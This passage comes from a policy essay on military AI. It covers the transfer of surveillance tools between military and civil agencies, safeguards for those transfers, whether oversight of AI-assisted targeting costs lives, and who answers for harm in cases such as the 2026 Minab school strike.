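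Staff have also moved between military and civil bodies. A Department of Homeland Security memo of April 2025 set out a legal route for using National Guard troops as immigration officers, even outside their home states, according to American Oversight's *DHS Memo Lays Out Dubious Legal Roadmap for Sidestepping Posse Comitatus Act* (2026). NOTUS's *DHS Memo Sought to Deputize National Guard for Immigration Arrests* reports that no troops have made immigration arrests, though some have done background immigration work and protected federal agents.

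Suppliers can carry methods between military and civil bodies without any formal transfer. Palantir, which builds the US military's Maven system, won a contract of about $30 million in April 2025 for software that helps the US immigration agency choose whom to deport. A supplier can easily offer one customer a feature it developed for the other, though having the same supplier does not mean that the two customers share data.

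None of these accounts shows an army giving a targeting model to a police force, though secrecy may hide such cases. The known transfers suggest that legislators should worry at least as much about images, purchased records and staff as about models.

### Safeguards for a transfer

**Fresh approval for each new purpose** is the most useful safeguard, because someone must review the new use before it begins. The German constitutional court's test would suit this review well. Under that test, approvers would refuse a transfer if the law would not let the new user collect the data itself.

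They should also check the system's settings, because a setting that is sensible for rescue could be intolerable for policing. Suppose the flood software searches 10,000 roofs, of which 100 have people on them. It finds 95 of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495. Rescuers make 590 checks, most of which find no one, but they save 95 households. At the border, the software searches 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 carry smuggled people. With the same error rates, it finds 19 of these and wrongly flags 499 others. More than 96 per cent of the drivers officers stop have done nothing wrong.

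Approval takes too long when people are stranded on roofs. Rivers flood regularly, so authorities can approve and test the flood use in advance.

Separate data stores limit what a borrower can do with the data later. FireGuard is a good model because fire agencies receive an alert instead of the satellite data. Separation offers less protection once developers have trained a model on shared footage, because deleting the footage does not undo the training. Separation can also stop people from connecting related facts. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised American agencies for failing to share what they knew about the hijackers.

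A loan with an expiry date ends unless someone makes a case for renewing it. This matters most after big events. The Department of Homeland Security was finalising a $115 million investment in counter-drone equipment for the 2026 World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary, and Biometric Update warns that such systems can become permanent. Expiry dates do not guarantee a real decision. Congress put one on Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Still, the expiry date forced a debate each time, and the last two renewals added restrictions. For software, the borrower's accounts should also expire on that date, so that access does not continue just because no one remembered to end it.

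A civilian lead means a civil official directs the work and the military only assists. In a flood, this keeps decisions with people who know the area and answer to its residents. But civilian control can also be used to justify using soldiers in civil jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Detailing Attorneys to the Department of Justice to Serve as Immigration Judges* (2025) concludes that military lawyers may serve as immigration judges and prosecutors if they do so full-time and entirely under civilian supervision.

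One military lawyer in Minnesota said he had received nearly 130 cases in a month, according to Law Dork's *Former military lawyers say use of JAG lawyers in Minnesota*. Former military lawyers told a court there that using military lawyers to prosecute ordinary civilian crimes violates the Posse Comitatus Act. Whether or not it does, putting civilians in charge does not limit how much civil work the military takes on, so that work needs a defined task and an end date.

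These safeguards would be stronger in a statute. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the scattered American rules on domestic deployment with a single law with enforceable limits and judicial review. That would help because almost nobody can enforce the present act. It would do little about data unless Congress also rewrote section 271, and the surveillance clauses in the pending defence bills do not settle the data problem either.

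### Research that crosses over

Some transfers start in a university laboratory, years before any agency is involved. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that the gap between civil and military uses is unusually small in AI, so armed forces can easily adapt civilian advances. Two of their examples, the Chinese military tool ChatBIT and the American military tool Defense Llama, were built from Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

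Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about the effect on science as well as on war. Governments that see civilian AI as a military asset may restrict publication or researchers' travel. Universities may place laboratories under classification rules, and military programmes may recruit scientists without telling them clearly what the work is for or letting them opt out. These dangers are plausible, but the paper presents them as scenarios and does not measure how often they occur.

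Civil AI law largely does not cover systems that are still being developed. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar exemption, except where testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

Existing review boards at American universities look mainly at risks to study participants. Under federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore check that volunteers agreed to appear in drone footage without having to ask whether an army will use the detector built from that footage.

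Many German universities have committees that advise on research with security risks, and dozens have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. The clauses are contentious, and Bavaria banned them in 2024, arguing that universities should be free to contribute to national defence. A committee that judges each project seems fairer than a clause, since a scientist might reasonably want to help protect a city from missiles but not to help track its residents.

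A university board cannot control a model after researchers have published it, and trying to foresee every misuse would block much harmless work. The board can do more when a laboratory accepts defence money, receives restricted data or delivers a tool to a particular agency, because the university can refuse the contract involved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for military systems that depend on modern AI and help to decide on, or advise on, the use of lethal force. A board using this test would examine a targeting project but pass a flood-mapping one, so it should reconsider the flood-mapping project if it later gains a military or police customer.

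## What oversight costs in speed, and who answers for harm

Review by a second analyst, a lawyer's opinion and a search for independent evidence all take time, which an enemy can use. This delay is the armed forces' best argument against adding such checks to AI-assisted targeting.

Suppose the software at the guarded camp flags a truck as a rocket launcher. An officer who fires within five minutes would destroy it before it launches, but a ten-minute review would let the rockets land and kill soldiers. Those deaths matter as much as the death of a driver in a mistaken strike. An opponent without such a review will usually fire first. Over a whole campaign, that opponent destroys more, loses less and may end the war sooner. A check meant to save lives can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, including civilian deaths if the war drags on. A country that loses will also have little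 say in how anyone uses AI afterwards.

### When a delay costs lives

The argument works only if a check delays the strike and the enemy can use the delay. Suppose software flags 100 parked trucks as rocket launchers and is wrong about ten of them. A strike takes ten minutes to arrive, and the real launchers drive off at a steady rate between ten and thirty minutes after detection, so a two-minute check lets nine of the 90 escape. If each one that escapes kills three people, the check leads to 27 deaths. It also stops seven of the ten wrong strikes, and if each of those would have killed four people, it prevents 28 deaths.

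With these figures, the check prevents barely more deaths than it leads to. If the software were wrong about only two trucks in 100, the same check would lead to about 29 deaths and prevent about six. If the targets were bridges, which cannot move, it would lead to none. Unless a force has measured its software's error rate, neither it nor its critics can know whether a check leads to more deaths than it prevents.

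The law of armed conflict requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, so they cannot decide simply by adding up the deaths on each side. Feasibility depends on the time available, so the law already allows a shorter check in an emergency.

| Situation | Before use | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence (seconds) | Testing; limits on area, hours and types of object; known routes for friendly and civil aircraft | A supervisor who can halt all firing | Replay of every engagement |
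| Moving target (minutes) | Agreed signs of hostile intent; a list of protected sites; a lawyer on shift | One look through a separate sensor; the commander's decision | Finding out who was hit; answering survivors' claims |
| Planned strike (hours or days) | Recent images; a search of public sources; legal and civilian-harm reviews | A last look for people nearby; power to abort | Comparing the damage with the target file |
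| Procurement (years) | Independent tests; disclosure of known failures | Monitoring of errors; power to suspend | Audit, correction or withdrawal |

**Missile defence.** A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 50 kilometres in about half a minute. In that time, an operator who spent ten seconds on each incoming object could examine only three, and a mass attack may contain dozens. Requiring a person to approve each interception would therefore be too slow. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* goes further, arguing that human oversight becomes less effective at correcting errors in a crisis, when people must decide quickly with incomplete information.

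That is a reason to do the checking earlier, through limits that commanders set in advance. Automated air defences already work this way, according to the War on the Rocks article on Iran. Replaying each engagement afterwards does not slow the response. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a minimum decision time, with an exception that allows fully autonomous engagement for particular missions. Missile defence would plainly need that exception.

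In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

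The commander had troops 300 metres away and little time. The software had apparently detected the vehicle correctly, but that did not show who was in it. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were trained on the compound, so a second look at the vehicle may not have been possible by then. More realistically, planners could have assigned one aircraft to watch the roads.

**Planned strikes.** On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that such a site would probably have been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades,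 and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

The pressure to strike quickly came from Washington, since a building does not move. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Planners had a military reason for speed, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But reviewers could have checked the targets before the day of the strikes. At half an hour per target, 20 people working six hours a day could check 1,000 in just over four days. Commanders could also have left any doubtful site for the second day of strikes.

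**Procurement.** The case for Hegseth's 30-day target is that a rival that fields a better model months earlier may gain a real advantage. But ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in the field. It wants suppliers to document tests, training data and known ways of failing before they can win a contract.

Slow purchasing also has causes other than oversight. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main American target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, and the Pentagon added very fast software to it more than five years later.

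### What faster targeting has gained

Most published figures on the speed gains come from officials or the supplier. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some of this saving may have little to do with AI. *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, a personal newsletter by chorrocks, reports that in March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described how Maven had merged eight or nine separate targeting systems. Staff who no longer copy data between systems will work faster even without AI recommendations.

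Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, makes the largest claim. In a television interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Taken literally, that is 1,300 to 2,600 times as many targets per person per week. Sankar's company sells the software, and he did not say how many of the targets came from lists that other people had spent years compiling, as the Minab site probably did.

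None of these figures comes from timing how long a lawyer or commander spent on a target, and none compares mistakes before and after. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. Even a program that identified every building correctly could still rely on a file that wrongly lists one of them as a naval base.

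Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays figures from the monitoring group Airwars, which recorded 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 39 to 52 for every 100 strikes. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) finds no evidence that the software reduced harm. The figures don't establish that it increased harm, because shortly before Maven arrived Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

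### Whether oversight is itself an advantage

The War on the Rocks article argues that good oversight helps a democracy win, because restraint holds alliances together, keeps voters willing to support an operation and lets a country influence the rules that others follow. It also argues that safeguards need not slow operations, because AI can check targets as well as find them. It proposes a "live red team", software that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while staff prepare the strike.

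Events after Minab lend some support to the claim about speed. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A single unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. If that account is right, the Pentagon could probably have had a fast check before the war but did not ask for one. Such a check needs sources outside the target database, and some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps.

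Accuracy checks are also useful on purely military grounds. Destroying the school used up two missiles and did no evident damage to the Revolutionary Guard's navy.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to confirm. The strike led to a damning United Nations report and angry letters from Congress, but accounts of the strike don't show that the United States lost an ally, a base or a battle as a result. Damage to a country's reputation may build up slowly, and leaders who expect a short war may ignore it. Restraint can also do harm. If officials let an enemy commander escape to protect ceasefire talks, he may kill more soldiers before the talks succeed. Supporters of oversight make a stronger case when they admit this and argue that the risk is often worth taking.

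### Who knew what at Minab

Minab is the best-documented recent case of a wrongful strike in which AI reportedly played a part, but Bloomberg's account comes from unnamed officials, and by 21 September the Pentagon had not released its report, which had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, describes a delay to a separate intelligence review.

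Officials who worked on the inquiry said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly adds that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Former officers told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. These accounts are compatible because some people left a wrong entry in a database and others trusted software to detect it.

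In 2019 an intelligence analyst saw that the site had changed and noted this in a system that was not connected to the target database. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry there. The analyst seems to have done the job reasonably well, and the later reviewers have more to explain. American military law punishes neglect of duty by service members, while civilian staff mostly face discipline or dismissal. After American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

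**The commander** would have seen a file that described a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though it is not clear why. The most important step for the commander is target vetting, an optional review in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is not publicly known whether anyone requested it. A commander who skipped vetting would be much harder to defend than one whose vetters missed a wall.

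A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". An American court-martial could try a commander, but the International Criminal Court probably could not, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

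Palantir, the developer, denies that it was responsible for the accuracy of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error. The families of the dead are unlikely to be able to test these claims in an American court. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It held that American law bars claims arising from combat and that the makers of the weapon system could not be liable either.

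The government can act against a supplier that misled it. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) explores a scenario in which someone has manipulated the published accuracy of a counter-drone system. A commander could not detect this in the field, so the paper places the responsibility on the government, which could have required the supplier to register its test plan before running the tests.

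Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. The officials who bought Maven on those terms should have known that it was not meant to catch outdated entries, but some users at Central Command thought it was. An on-screen warning or an hour of training might have corrected that belief. No criminal law punishes an official for buying a tool and explaining it badly, so the likely sanctions are a critical audit or a reprimand.

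US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, cutting several teams by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that incentives and political resistance to accountability undermine human oversight in ways that technology does not explain, and the staff cuts fit this argument well.

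Cutting staff is normally a lawful policy choice, so a defence secretary answers for it mainly to the president, Congress and voters. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the identification. From January, the new Democratic majorities can subpoena the Pentagon for the answer.

### What an investigation needs

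An investigator at Minab would need different records for each of these people.

| Person | What the investigator must establish | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether anyone tried to correct the entry | The 2019 note; the database's history of edits; the dates of the images reviewers opened |
| Commander | What the approver saw, and whether anyone asked for vetting | The file as displayed; vetting requests; legal advice; the time of each step |
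| Developer | Whether Maven could have flagged old data | The version in use on 28 February; its outputs; faults the company knew about |
| Purchaser | What users learned about Maven's limits | The contract; test results; training material |
| Minister | Who kept civilian-harm staff out of the planning, and after what warnings | Staffing orders; internal objections; planning instructions |

Palantir has changed Maven since the strike, so a test on today's version would not show what staff could see in February. Investigators need a preserved copy of the February version that they can run again with the same data.

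*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions in a form that supports independent review as well as internal record-keeping. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns AI-driven cyber operations, treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, and points out that answering one does not settle the others. At Minab, knowing that the missiles were American does not establish who inside Central Command should have found the school.

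Records also help investigators judge which check would have prevented the strike. At Minab, a link between the two databases, a comparison of old and new satellite images, or an internet search that found the school's website might each have been enough. Preventing the strike looks easier in hindsight than it was, because investigators know which target was wrong, while planners had more than 1,000 to examine. Even so, if an automated comparison had falsely flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 sound targets, staff would have had 50 extra files to read, which would have taken 25 hours at half an hour each.

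### Whether there is a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns to act in ways that its makers and users cannot predict or control, it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot take the blame itself. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, apply the idea to military AI that makes value judgements, and think legal and moral responsibility may no longer coincide there. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) makes the more political charge that "shared but diffused responsibility becomes a mechanism of evasion" for states.

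Many military lawyers would reply that command responsibility already covers the problem. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A commander cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming subordinates or their software.

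This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake usually has not committed one. If everyone under the commander erred in good faith, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

A commander who approves a strike also has a personal duty to verify the target. This makes the responsibility gap much narrower for decision support than for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because an identifiable person gave the order and can be asked what they checked. A gap remains when everyone relied on someone else and each had a fairly good excuse. At Minab, users trusted Maven to flag old data, Palantir left the data to the government, and commanders had an approved target list.

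The same thing happened before AI-assisted targeting was common. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime. It disciplined nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 2021, which killed ten civilians. AI can widen this existing gap in accountability by giving more people a plausible reason to think that a person or a program had already checked. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection may gradually fall in this way. If every staff officer relies on a program's score, relying on it starts to look reasonable, and a court or an inquiry may excuse it.

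People may also be slow to recognise that responsibility has moved to whoever designed the choices. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), an AI system limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible actions. The number of options did not change how responsible the overseers judged the AI and its developer to be.

Australia tries to settle in advance who answers for harm. Its defence policy requires an identifiable person, called the Accountable Officer, to answer for whatever each AI-enabled function does or decides, and forbids passing that duty to a machine. Officers must document every delegation and handover, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). At Minab, such a rule would have given investigators a person to question first. It would not have made that officer guilty, and an officer with no power over the database, the staff cuts or the date of the attack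 would have been a convenient scapegoat. The post is therefore worth having only if the officer can refuse to let a unit use the system.

Compensation need not wait for any of this. A state is responsible for its forces' violations of the law of armed conflict, no matter which official was at fault, and owes reparation for them. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. The settlement took eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice, which can hear a claim only against a state that has consented. Individuals have even less leverage than states. The American military rejected Barakat's claim over the attack at Barisha, opened a second review after NPR investigated, and never released the result.
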